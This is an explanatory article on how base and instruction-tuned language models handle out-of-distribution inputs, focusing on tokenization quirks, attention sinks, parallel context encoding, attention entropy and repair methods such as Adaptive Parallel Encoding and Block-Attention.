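# Out-of-distribution inputs to instruction-tuned and base language models

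## What makes an input out-of-distribution for a language model?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that a model's training process would almost never have produced. Large language models receive such inputs fairly often. For example, a program may split a word into the wrong pieces or join documents that the model processed separately, and users sometimes paste the same word five hundred times. The effect depends on what is unusual about the input and on how far developers have taken the model's training. A base model has learned only to predict the next piece of text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that developers have trained further to answer requests, and the two often respond differently to the same input.

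### From prompt to prediction

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers. A tokenizer first splits a prompt, such as "Paris is the capital of", into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Common words like these usually get one token each, and many models add a special start token in front. The model then looks up a vector for each token. This vector is the token's first hidden state, and each layer updates it. Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta whose weights anyone can download, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers.

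A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's hidden state separately. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, give the standard formulas. From the hidden state $h_i$ of token $i$, the layer computes a query $q_i = h_i W_Q$, a key $k_i = h_i W_K$ and a value $v_i = h_i W_V$, where the three matrices come from training. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

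$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

with $d$ the length of the vectors. The layer then adds up the values $v_j$, each multiplied by its weight, and feeds the result back into the hidden state of token $i$. In the example, the query of "of" can match the keys of "capital" and "Paris", so their values flow into its hidden state. Each layer has several such units, called heads, with matrices of their own.

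The sum in the formula stops at $i$ because of the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The hidden states of "Paris" are therefore the same whatever text follows, so software can compute its keys and values once and store them in the key-value cache. The cache saves a great deal of computation, and it also lets engineers assemble contexts that the model never processed as one text.

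Apart from the mask, nothing in the attention formula depends on word order, so a position encoding supplies that information. Most recent open models use rotary encoding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key, but not the values, by an angle that grows with the token's position. The match between two tokens then depends on the distance between them.

After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the final token, "of", into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. "France" should get most of the probability. Software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

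Perplexity measures how well a language model's predictions fit a given text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, their average is 1.39, and the exponential of 1.39 is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens. If the last token's probability were 0.001 instead, the perplexity would be 20. One surprising token can therefore dominate the perplexity of a short text, which is a problem when using perplexity to detect OOD inputs.

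Attention weights must add up to one, even when no earlier token is useful. Trained models put the surplus on a token that carries little meaning, usually the first, which Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named the attention sink in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They ran Llama-2-13B over a long book with a cache that held only 1,024 tokens. Perplexity was 5,158 when the cache held just the most recent tokens, and 5.40 when it held the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the content of the sink hardly matters. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that the sink keeps deep models from mixing information between tokens too thoroughly. On their account, a head with nothing to contribute attends to a token with a very small value vector and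 so changes almost nothing. Instruction tuning seems to preserve attention sinks. Gu and colleagues count a head as having a sink if the first token gets more than 30% of its attention on average. By that measure, 99.02% of heads have a sink in the base version of Llama-3-8B and 98.85% in the chat version. Mistral-7B shows a larger drop, from 97.49% to 88.34%.

### Base models, instruction-tuned models and the chat template

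*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows how two large models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base gives the right name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar, which resembles the web pages it was trained on. Tülu 3 405B, an instruction-tuned model, answers in two sentences and stops.

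Turning a base model into an instruction-tuned one usually takes several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the base model on requests paired with good answers. The objective is still next-token prediction, but developers normally exclude the request from the loss, so this stage trains the model to produce answers, not to predict what users write. Preference tuning then favours answers that people or other models rate more highly. Many recent training methods add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics.

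All these stages rely on a chat template, a fixed format that turns a conversation into one sequence of tokens. In a common version, each turn consists of an opening marker, the name of the role (system, user or assistant), the message and a closing marker. The markers are special tokens with their own entries in the vocabulary. The prompt ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. A template may also contain a default system message. *Stemma* (2026) points out that the software inserts this message when the user has supplied none. The model's input can therefore differ from what the user typed.

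The base model's training distribution is therefore pretraining text, while the instruction-tuned model's also includes formatted conversations. Outsiders can rarely inspect both, but they can for the Olmo 3 models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on selected data, a further stage on long documents, and then the conversational stages. The midtraining data already include instructions and worked reasoning, laid out as plain text with line breaks, so the two distributions are less distinct than the names "base" and "instruction-tuned" suggest.

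Ettinger and colleagues kept the special tokens out of midtraining because, in trial runs that included them, the models scattered the tokens through their answers and the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 49.43 to 0. They attribute most of this drop to the scoring software, which could no longer find the answers. A template written in ordinary text lowered the score only to 46.02, so the unfamiliar tokens caused the larger drop.

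A base model from another family is also sensitive to chat formatting. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produces gibberish when given a chat-formatted prompt. This is a passing remark about one small model, but it raises a problem for any comparison of base and tuned models. If both get the same formatted prompt, the format itself may be OOD for the base model. If each gets its own format, the experiment can't separate the effect of tuning from the effect of the template. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* gave each model its own format and acknowledges this confound.

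### Distribution shift

The formal vocabulary is older than language models. Training inputs follow a distribution P, inputs in use follow a distribution Q, and a difference between them is a distribution shift. The best-known kind is covariate shift, which *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) traces to Shimodaira's work in 2000. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines it by two conditions, which in the present notation are

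$$P(x) \neq Q(x), \qquad P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the input and $y$ the right answer. The mix of questions changes, but each question keeps its answer. A model that learned from algebra problems and now gets geometry faces covariate shift. If a country elects a new prime minister, the old question about who holds the office has a new answer, and the second condition fails.

Covariate shift can cause errors because training lowers the average error under P. Inputs that are very rare under P contribute almost nothing to that average, so training has little direct effect on how the model responds to them. Those responses depend on how the model extrapolates from other inputs, which it may do well or badly.

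The definition has a gap where OOD inputs lie. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that $P(y \mid x)$ has no fixed value for an input to which P assigns zero probability, so any answer is compatible with the training distribution. The claim that the right answer "stays the same" must then rest on something else, which in practice is human judgement. For example, a person can tell that a badly tokenized arithmetic question still has the same solution. Such judgements are less certain for open-ended requests. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the task rule, the tools or the safety policy can change between pretraining and use, as well as the wording of prompts.

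P and Q also describe whole populations, while an engineer often has to judge a single input. Low probability under P is not a sufficient test, because at a perplexity of 10 even an ordinary text of 100 tokens has a probability of one in $10^{100}$. An input is unusual only relative to typical training data, and it can differ from that data in quite different ways.

### Four levels of unusualness

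An input can be unusual in its subject or style, in its token sequence, in its structure, or in the hidden states that result.

Most people think of an out-of-distribution input as one whose subject or style differs from the training data. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama3-8B on real prompts from one place, such as Tokyo, and tested them on prompts from another, such as California. The software splits and processes both sets of prompts in the same way, and only what people write about and how they write it differ.

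A token sequence can be unusual even when the text it encodes is ordinary. Llama-2-7B's tokenizer turns "advanced" into a single token, but a program can bypass the tokenizer and supply "ad" and "vanced" instead, which are both in the vocabulary. Such a split is called a non-canonical tokenization. Random tokens and long runs of one repeated token are also unusual at the token level.

An input can be out-of-distribution in its structure, meaning its attention mask and token positions, even when its text and tokens are ordinary. Models normally read a prompt with sequential encoding, in which each token can attend to all earlier ones. In parallel encoding, software processes several documents separately, often giving each the same starting position, and lets only the final question attend to all of them. Models don't see this arrangement in training. Some developers do hide documents from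 one another when they pack several into one training sequence, as Ettinger and colleagues did in Olmo 3's long-document stage, but then no later token can attend to more than one of them.

Hidden states are the level closest to behaviour, since the model computes its next-token probabilities from them alone. However, how strange an input is does not reliably predict how strange its hidden states are.

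Barbero and colleagues trained language models of about 120 million parameters with a start token always in first place, then gave them ordinary text without it. The share of heads with an attention sink fell from 90.84% to 0.05%, and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56 (a rise in perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900). Other models in the experiment, trained without a fixed start token, used whatever token came first as the sink. Their loss was nearly the same with or without the start token (2.69 against 2.70). Ordinary text without a start token can therefore greatly impair one model but not another with nearly the same training. The team also examined hidden states in Gemma 7B, a much larger model. When they changed one word in a sentence, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the other tokens' hidden states if the start token was missing.

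Split words show the opposite case. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) reports that models reassemble split words into word-level hidden states in their early to middle layers, although for 23% of multi-token words the researchers could never recover the whole word from the last token. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) tested how well this works in Llama-2-7B by cutting single-token words in two and comparing the hidden state of the last piece, near the end of the network, with that of the intact word. The cosine similarity was 0.94 for "folder" cut after "fo", but only 0.51 for "food" cut at the same place. The tokenizer would not normally produce either split, yet the first gives a nearly normal hidden state and the second does not. Among the fifth of split words with the highest similarity, the model's most likely next token matched that for the intact word 78% of the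 time, against 24% in the lowest fifth. For "advanced", the result depends on the cut. After "ad" and "vanced" the model predicts sensible continuations such as "technology", but after "advance" and "d" it predicts "raft", apparently because it processes the "d" as the start of a new word.

A more chaotic sequence does not always disrupt the model's internal processing more. Gu and colleagues gave the base version of Llama-3-8B sequences of 64 tokens. On natural text, 99.02% of attention heads had an attention sink, and on tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, 91.23% still did. On one token repeated 64 times, none did, even though a repeated word looks far more like language than random tokens do. The repetition removes the sink because of how the network recognises a first token.

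### The trouble with "outside the training data"

Misspelled text is a doubtful example of an OOD input, because the web is full of typos and a model such as Llama 3.1 8B has presumably seen many. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this problem in *At the Edge of Understanding* and begin with a model small enough to control. They trained a 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2, with one character per token, only on TinyStories, a collection of machine-written stories that they expected to be free of typos, so typos are new to this model. When every word contained a typo, nearly 30% more features were active in the model's hidden states, as counted by a sparse autoencoder (a tool that breaks a hidden state down into a few active components).

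Misspelling only 5% of the words in questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 66.7% to 51.01%. This large drop does not establish that the misspelled questions were outside the training data, because inputs that are rare or simply harder to read could have the same effect.

Researchers can seldom check the training data directly. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. The average was about 40 out of 100, and training data was among the most opaque subjects. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Much of the research into OOD inputs depends on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models, and outsiders can examine these models' weights but not their training text. No company in the index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with its tests.

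Even when a model's training data is public, it can be hard to tell whether an input is new. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data for items that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of those in CodeForces, a set of harder ones. The MBPP result is perhaps unsurprising because its tasks are so basic (flattening a nested list, for instance), but the CodeForces result is harder to explain this way. Standard filters look mainly for matching strings, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. A failed text search is therefore weak evidence that an input is new. *From Approximation to Emergence*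 also warns that a model can look robust merely because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data.

A researcher who knows the tokenizer and the training code can often tell that they would not produce a given token split or attention mask, without reading the corpus. Subject and style can't be checked this way, and Seegmiller and Preum stress that no one knows the true distribution over texts. They therefore choose the fine-tuning prompts themselves, which lets them compare new prompts with a known distribution P. This P covers only fine-tuning, not pretraining.

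## What goes wrong inside a model that reads several contexts in parallel?

Parallel encoding changes only the structure of a prompt, so researchers can give a model the same prompt in a familiar and an unfamiliar structure and attribute any difference in its answers to the structure. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Attention Entropy is a Key Factor* that the base model Llama-3.1-8B went from almost perfect to almost useless at recalling a planted fact when they split 8,000 tokens of context into 16 pieces encoded in parallel.

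### How parallel encoding works

Many prompts contain parts that do not depend on one another, such as documents from a search engine or solved examples. In sequential encoding, each part still attends to everything before it. *Parallel Context Windows for Large Language Models* (Ratner, Levine and colleagues, 2022) proposed processing the parts in parallel to fit more text into models that could take only a few thousand tokens.

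Suppose the context is 8,000 tokens long and a short question follows it. The software splits the context into $P$ pieces, here eight of 1,000 tokens each, and numbers the positions in each piece from 0 to 999. The attention mask lets a token attend to itself and to earlier tokens in its own piece, but not to tokens in the other seven. The question starts at position 1,000, and the tokens of both the question and the answer can attend to all eight pieces. Because the pieces share the same position numbers, they are all equally near the question, and each position from 0 to 999 holds eight different tokens.

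The saving comes from the number of token pairs for which the model must compute attention. In sequential encoding the first token attends to one token (itself), the second to two, and so on, which makes $1 + 2 + \dots + N = N(N+1)/2$ pairs for a context of $N$ tokens. In parallel encoding each piece has $N/P$ tokens, and there are $P$ pieces:

$$P \cdot \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{N}{P}\left(\frac{N}{P} + 1\right) = \frac{N(N+P)}{2P}$$

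With $N$ = 8,000 and $P$ = 8, the number of pairs falls from about 32 million to 4 million. A 50-token question adds roughly 400,000 pairs either way, and the feed-forward networks still process every token. A piece's keys and values also no longer depend on the other pieces, so software can store and reuse them in later prompts. The order of the pieces stops mattering too, which a technique called Set-Based Prompting exploits.

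The attention mask seems to do more harm than the restarted positions. Under rotary encoding, attention depends only on the distance between tokens, so a piece processed alone has the same hidden states wherever its numbering starts. Restarting the positions can therefore only affect how the question's tokens attend to the pieces. Zhang and colleagues also tested positions that continue from one piece to the next and found similar overall trends.

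Ratner and colleagues reported gains from parallel windows. With three windows, the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA sorted bank customers' queries into 77 categories with 67.8% accuracy, up from 54.5% with an ordinary prompt. However, the three windows held three times as many solved examples as the ordinary prompt, which was already full. The result shows that more examples can outweigh the harm from a few parallel windows, but measuring that harm requires keeping the content the same.

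### How much accuracy the model loses

Zhang and colleagues kept the content fixed. They took Llama-3.1-8B without any fine-tuning, changed only its mask and positions, and tested contexts of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens on four families of tasks. The first was plain next-token prediction on books and mathematical texts, with the last 1,000 tokens in the role of the question. In the second, the model had to classify a sentence after seeing solved examples in the prompt. The third was retrieval-based question answering, where the context consists of documents from a search. The fourth was synthetic recall, such as finding a sentence planted in a long text or the value that belongs to a key in a long list. The results for 8,000 tokens, averaged within each family, were:

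| Pieces | Perplexity (lower is better) | Learning from examples (%) | Retrieval-based questions (%) | Synthetic recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sequential) | 5.35 | 66.0 | 60.3 | 99.5 |
| 2 | 5.66 | 63.6 | 59.5 | 94.8 |
| 4 | 6.16 | 57.2 | 50.8 | 81.6 |
| 8 | 6.92 | 44.4 | 48.8 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 7.97 | 34.0 | 41.8 | 2.2 |
| 64 | 10.46 | 10.8 | 33.0 | 0.0 |

Splitting the context into two pieces does little damage, but with more pieces the effect depends on the task. Synthetic recall collapses between four and sixteen pieces. The answer in these tasks is an arbitrary string that appears in one place, so the model has to concentrate its attention on a few tokens and copy them exactly. Retrieval-based questions suffer less, because a model may remember the answer from pretraining or find it in more than one document. Next-token prediction suffers least, presumably because most words in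 the last 1,000 tokens depend mainly on the text just before them, which the model reads normally.

Cutting 4,000 tokens into 8 pieces, 8,000 into 16, or 16,000 into 32 gives pieces of about 500 tokens in each case. Accuracy at learning from examples is similar across the three (29.2%, 34.0% and 33.6%), but synthetic recall falls from 25.9% to 2.2% to zero. Learning from examples seems to suffer when each piece is short and holds few examples that the model can read together, and recall when there are many pieces to search.

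Two other base models followed the same pattern. At eight pieces and 8,000 tokens, synthetic recall fell from 97.4% to 16.3% in Mistral-7B-v0.3 and from 60.7% to 3.6% in Qwen2-7B.

### Attention entropy

To find out what had changed inside the model, Zhang and colleagues looked at how widely the question's tokens spread their attention. They measured this with attention entropy,

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

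where $p_i$ is the attention weight on token $i$. If a token divides its attention equally among four others, each weight is 0.25 and the entropy is $\log 4$, or 1.39. If the weights are 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, the first term contributes 0.14 and the other three 0.15 each, for a total of 0.59. The exponential of the entropy gives an effective number of tokens, just as perplexity gives an effective number of choices. It is 4 in the first case and 1.8 in the second.

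Under parallel encoding, the entropy of the question's attention was much higher than normal and rose with the number of pieces. Across all the next-token prediction runs, its average over layers and heads ranged from about 3 to about 5.5, equivalent to spreading attention evenly over 20 tokens and nearly 250 tokens, respectively. Entropy correlated with the logarithm of perplexity at about 0.95. *APE* (2025), which proposes a way to sharpen the attention again, also found a flatter distribution when it split 900 tokens into five parallel chunks.

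The correlation between entropy and perplexity is weak evidence that one causes the other, because the points differ mainly in the number of pieces, and both measures rise with that number. Anything else that grows with the number of pieces would also correlate with perplexity. Zhang and colleagues caution that the correlation does not establish a cause.

They then looked for the source of the entropy. Under parallel encoding, the logits (the scaled products of queries and keys that go into the softmax) were smaller in average size and the keys were shorter. In a normal text, key vectors tend to get longer along the sequence, but a piece that the model encodes alone starts from the beginning and never reaches the later, longer keys. The rotation that encodes position does not change a vector's length, so the difference must already be present in the hidden states.

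Shorter keys can flatten attention. In the four-token example, weights of 0.85 and 0.05 correspond to logits 2.83 apart. Halving the length of every key without changing its direction halves every logit, and therefore the gap. The top token's weight falls to 0.58, the others rise to 0.14 each, and the entropy rises from 0.59 to 1.14. Real keys also change direction, and the average size of the logits is only indirect evidence of how flat attention is, because adding the same number to all of them leaves the weights unchanged. Zhang and colleagues leave open why the hidden states change in this way, but suspect a complex interaction between several kinds of layers.

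### An attention sink in every piece

The shortest keys belonged to the first tokens of each piece, which are attention sinks. A short key can still receive a lot of attention if it points in a similar direction to most queries. A normal prompt has one sink, at the start. In parallel encoding, the first token of every piece can attend only to itself, just like the first token of a whole text, so the model turns it into another sink. Acharya, Jia and Ginsburg (2024), in *Star Attention*, plotted the attention over a 4,000-token text split into 512-token chunks and found a spike at the start of each chunk. *KV Packet* (2026) reports the same spikes in a Llama model at the start of every separately stored document.

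Extra sinks take attention away from the content. A head might normally give 60% of its attention to the sink and 40% to the rest of the context. If there are eight sinks of the same strength and the content's logits stay the same, the ratio of sinks to content becomes 480 to 40, and the content gets under 8% of the attention. Actual sinks will differ in strength, but the example shows how a few tokens with little meaning could disturb a whole prompt.

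Acharya and colleagues tested whether removing the extra sinks helps. They put a copy of the first block, which they call an anchor, in front of every later block during encoding and then discarded the copy's keys and values. The sinks form on the copy and disappear with it. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, on recall tasks with 64,000 tokens in blocks of 16,000. Accuracy was 99.5% with ordinary attention, 60.1% without anchors and 97.6% with them. An anchor of random tokens still gave 90.6%, so at this length most of the benefit did not depend on the anchor's content. The content mattered more at 128,000 tokens, where accuracy was 73.8% without an anchor, 82.6% with random tokens and 97.5% with the real first block.

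An anchor made of one constant token reduced accuracy to zero, far below the result with no anchor. A likely reason is that a long run of one token does not form a normal sink, as Gu and colleagues found in Llama-3-8B.

Sinks cannot be the whole explanation, though. They occupy only the first few tokens of a block, yet accuracy dropped substantially when Acharya and colleagues shortened the anchor, so they conclude that anchors must do something else as well. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) also found that sinks were not enough. It gave 500 solved examples, in blocks of 50, to a long-context version of Llama 2. A shared sink block helped a great deal but did not bring accuracy close to normal. When each block could also attend to the block before it, the model recovered 94% of its normal performance, apparently because the blocks had lacked information from their neighbours.

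### Does high entropy cause the failure?

Zhang and colleagues tried to answer this by lowering the entropy in two ways and checking whether performance improved.

The first was a shared prefix, a one-sentence instruction placed in front of the context that every piece could attend to. The prefix became the common sink, so the pieces no longer formed their own. The wording hardly mattered, and in preliminary trials even line breaks worked. The prefix lowered the entropy, but the entropy still rose above the normal level as the number of pieces grew.

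The other method, selective attention, changes the attention weights directly. For each piece, the software adds up the five largest weights from the question to the piece's tokens. It keeps the $K$ pieces with the highest totals, sets the weights on all other pieces to zero and rescales the remaining weights so that they add up to one. For tasks with a clear question, all heads and all question tokens in a layer use the same selected pieces. Entropy fell further than with the prefix, and in some settings it fell below its level in sequential encoding.

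Both methods improved performance in all four task families, especially with many pieces. The prefix helped more with learning from examples, where the model may need examples from many pieces, and selection helped more with retrieval-based questions and synthetic recall. The hardest setting, 64 pieces in 8,000 tokens, gives an idea of the size of the gains from selection:

| Task | Sequential (%) | 64 pieces (%) | 64 pieces with selection (%) | Share of the loss recovered |
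|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from examples | 66.0 | 10.8 | 36.0 ($K$ = 5) | 46% |
| Retrieval-based questions | 60.3 | 33.0 | 48.8 ($K$ = 5) | 58% |
| Synthetic recall | 99.5 | 0.0 | 24.9 ($K$ = 2) | 25% |

Zhang and colleagues chose $K$ for each task using these same results, so the scores slightly overstate how well the method works. With $K$ = 2 for every task, the first two scores would be 33.0% and 48.5%.

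This is better evidence than the correlation, because performance changed when the researchers intervened. The prefix also helped Qwen2-7B less and lowered its entropy less, which is consistent with entropy affecting performance. But both methods change more than entropy. The prefix changes the hidden states of every piece. Selection removes most of the irrelevant text from what the question tokens can attend to, which could help regardless of entropy. With $K$ = 2, each layer reads only two pieces, and the model performs well with that many anyway.

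Some of the results also suggest that entropy is not the full cause. Restricting attention to a single piece ($K$ = 1) did worse than $K$ = 2 in all three families in the table (26.0%, 45.8% and 21.6%), though it should have worked best if the model needed only low entropy. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the keys of the separately encoded pieces with those from a normal sequential run, leaving the values unchanged. Attention weights depend only on queries and keys, so this should bring the attention pattern much closer to normal. Except in next-token prediction, however, it did not consistently beat the prefix and selection combined. The values must therefore be defective too, and entropy does not measure them.

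A more basic limitation of entropy is that it ignores where the attention goes. The weights 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.59 whether the 0.85 falls on the right answer or on a wrong one. Peng, Tang and Jia (2026), in *Where Should a KV-Cache Repair Budget Go?*, found that misdirected attention is a serious problem in practice. They tested Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on passages that the models had encoded one at a time. Each passage followed a shared instruction, and the software gave it its normal position afterwards. The models still failed on between 19% and 100% of the questions that they had answered under sequential encoding and could not answer without the context. Of all the passages, the one with the answer received the most total attention from the question in at most 12.5% of cases. Most often, the last passage before the question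 received the most.

The loss also depended on what the other passages contained. It was usually smallest when they came from Thoreau's *Walden* and larger when they were of the same kind as the passage with the answer. On general-knowledge questions, passages about similar subjects made it larger still, and in 40–63% of cases the answer named something from another passage that wasn't in the right one. Giving all the other passages their normal keys and values helped more than giving the passage with the answer its own, so much of the harm seems to come from wrong passages competing too strongly with the right one.

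Competition of this kind also occurs in ordinary sequential prompts. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) tested five models of up to 3 billion parameters and measured how much attention reached the sentence with the answer. This attention explained 35–58% of the variation in the models' loss across trials, while context length explained at most 8%. Thousands of tokens of neutral filler did almost no harm to four of the models, but statements that gave a rival answer did great harm. Liu did not intervene on attention and calls the evidence predictive, not causal. Still, attention on the evidence looks like a better candidate for the cause than average entropy. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) tested interventions in small models that processed their prompts sequentially. Shifting attention towards existing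 function words such as commas did not improve predictions, but inserting new commas did. The paper concludes that the information in these tokens' hidden states matters more than how much attention they receive.

Finally, some questions need information that parallel encoding never produces. If one page introduces a person and the next refers to her only as "her", a model that encodes the second page alone cannot store who she is in that page's keys and values. Ma, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Kamera*, tested two vision-language models on questions about two-page documents. Accuracy stayed at 0.57 for questions that needed only one page. For questions that connected the two, it fell from 0.41 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.28 to 0.15 in the other. Blocking attention from the second page to the first in an otherwise normal pass, with all positions unchanged, reproduced the loss.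 Sharper attention cannot repair this, because the stored keys and values do not contain the connection between the pages.

High entropy is therefore best understood as a symptom with several causes. Duplicated sinks and unusually short keys cause part of it, and a shared prefix or selection can reduce that part with little extra compute. Missing links between pieces and competition from wrong passages are separate problems, and either can occur when entropy is normal.

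### The instruction-tuned version

Instruction tuning does not seem to prevent these problems. Zhang and colleagues repeated the tests at 8,000 tokens with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the plots show the same pattern as for the base model. Performance falls and entropy rises as the number of pieces grows, and both remedies help. The instruction-tuned model appears to lose somewhat more on retrieval-based questions, since it starts higher and ends about as low. On books and mathematical texts, its perplexity is higher than the base model's even with sequential encoding, and its worst perplexity is about 14, compared with 10.46 for the base model.

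The similarity is unsurprising because instruction tuning normally uses the same causal mask as pretraining, so the model still never has to combine pieces that it encoded separately. The tuned models that Peng and colleagues tested also did poorly, and Acharya and colleagues found the same dependence on anchor size in base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama.

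## How can a model be made to use contexts that were encoded separately?

When software encodes five documents separately and joins their keys and values, the model can still answer many questions about them. This is surprising because its training didn't require keys from different texts to be comparable. Most of the evidence on this partial success, and on how to recover the lost performance, comes from instruction-tuned models.

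### Why separate encoding works at all

Keys from all the documents share one softmax. If the keys of one document pointed in a systematically different direction, the question would match its tokens too strongly or too weakly. *APE*, the 2025 paper on Adaptive Parallel Encoding, offers a reason this does not happen. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, the first tokens of different texts have keys with a cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. Later keys are all at a similar, wide angle to the first key, which therefore seems to act as a common reference direction. The lengths of keys and values also vary little between texts.

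The argument has a gap, because keys at the same angle to a common axis form a cone, and two keys on opposite sides of a cone can still point in quite different directions. The paper therefore tests the idea by rotating the first token's key in Llama-3-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA questions, which need facts from two documents. Under sequential encoding, performance held at every angle. Under parallel encoding, it fell once the rotation exceeded 150 degrees if all contexts shared one axis of rotation, but from 90 degrees if each context had its own random axis. Agreement between the first keys therefore matters in itself, though the test gives less evidence about the other keys, which it did not rotate.

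### Adaptive Parallel Encoding

Adaptive Parallel Encoding corrects three remaining mismatches without any training.

One is the extra attention sink in every context, which a shared prefix prevents, as in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues.

A second kind of duplication occurs just before the question, where attention logits rise steeply. In an ordinary prompt only the last document ends there, but in parallel encoding every document does, so attention spreads over all the endings. Lowering the attention temperature, by dividing the context's logits by a $T$ below 1, sharpens attention again.

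The temperature also changes how much attention the context receives in total, and a scaling factor $S$ below 1 compensates for this. Let $s_j = q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$ be the logit of token $j$, $C$ the set of context tokens, and $O$ all other tokens (the prefix, the question and the answer so far). With

$$Z_C = \sum_{j \in C} \exp(s_j/T), \qquad Z_O = \sum_{j \in O} \exp(s_j),$$

the attention weight of a context token becomes

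$$a_j = \frac{\exp(s_j/T)}{Z_C} \cdot \frac{Z_C^{\,S}}{Z_C^{\,S} + Z_O}.$$

The first fraction divides attention among the context tokens, and the second sets the context's total share. Setting $T = S = 1$ gives ordinary attention.

Suppose two context tokens have logits of 4 and 2, and $Z_O$ is 62. Ordinary attention gives the context half of the total, with 88% of that half going to the first token. With $T$ = 0.5, the first token gets 98% of the context's attention, but the context also gets 98% of the total, leaving almost nothing for the question. Also setting $S$ = 0.5 lowers the context's share to 47% without changing how it is split between the two tokens.

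On sets of conversational questions, Llama3-ChatQA-1.5-8B kept about 98% of its sequential score when it received the same retrieved passages. On tasks with solved examples in the prompt, four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters kept 93% on average. Their accuracy rose with each step:

| Method | GSM8K (%) | TriviaQA (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain parallel encoding | 38.25 | 67.99 | 63.09 |
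| With shared prefix | 50.42 | 70.76 | 63.70 |
| With prefix and temperature | 51.15 | 71.03 | 64.49 |
| With all three | 53.62 | 72.64 | 66.62 |

The prefix accounts for most of the improvement on GSM8K and TriviaQA. The temperature helps little without the scaling factor, which corrects its side effect. The largest remaining gap to sequential encoding is on GSM8K, whose worked solutions involve several steps of reasoning.

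With 128,000 tokens of context, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct finished its answers up to 4.5 times faster. The paper also reports higher scores than sequential encoding on long documents, but in that comparison the parallel prompts held passages of up to 4,000 words and the sequential ones held passages of 200. The effect of the repair therefore can't be separated from the effect of the extra text. The results are also sensitive to $T$ and $S$, which the researchers chose by a search on a small validation set.

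### Training for the new structure

Developers can instead train the model on separately encoded contexts. In *Block-Attention for Efficient Prefilling*, Ma, Wang and Lan (2024) fine-tuned all the weights of the instruction-tuned model Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT. They used normal supervised fine-tuning, but divided each prompt into blocks and applied the attention mask of parallel encoding. The training data consisted of 20,000 questions, each with ten retrieved passages, and the 23% of the model's original instruction data that simple rules could divide into blocks. They trained the model on each example with both the new mask and the ordinary one.

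Before training, the block mask lowered average accuracy on four question-answering sets from 66.1% to 49.9%. After 500 to 1,000 training steps, accuracy with the mask was 70.0%, higher than the original score because the training data contained similar questions. A fairer comparison is the same model trained on the same data with ordinary attention, which averaged 71.3%, so the mask lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. The block-trained model could still read normally, averaging 71.8% with ordinary attention.

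The training transfers less well to longer lists of similar passages. Peng and colleagues tested the released model on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, with up to 30 passages per prompt. Of the questions that the model could answer only with the context, it failed on 60% when it encoded the passages separately. When they rebuilt the prompts in the format of the training data, the model answered 68% of the questions with 30 passages under ordinary attention and 35% when it encoded the passages separately. With ten passages, as in training, the figures were 67% and 50%, a loss of 17 points instead of 33.

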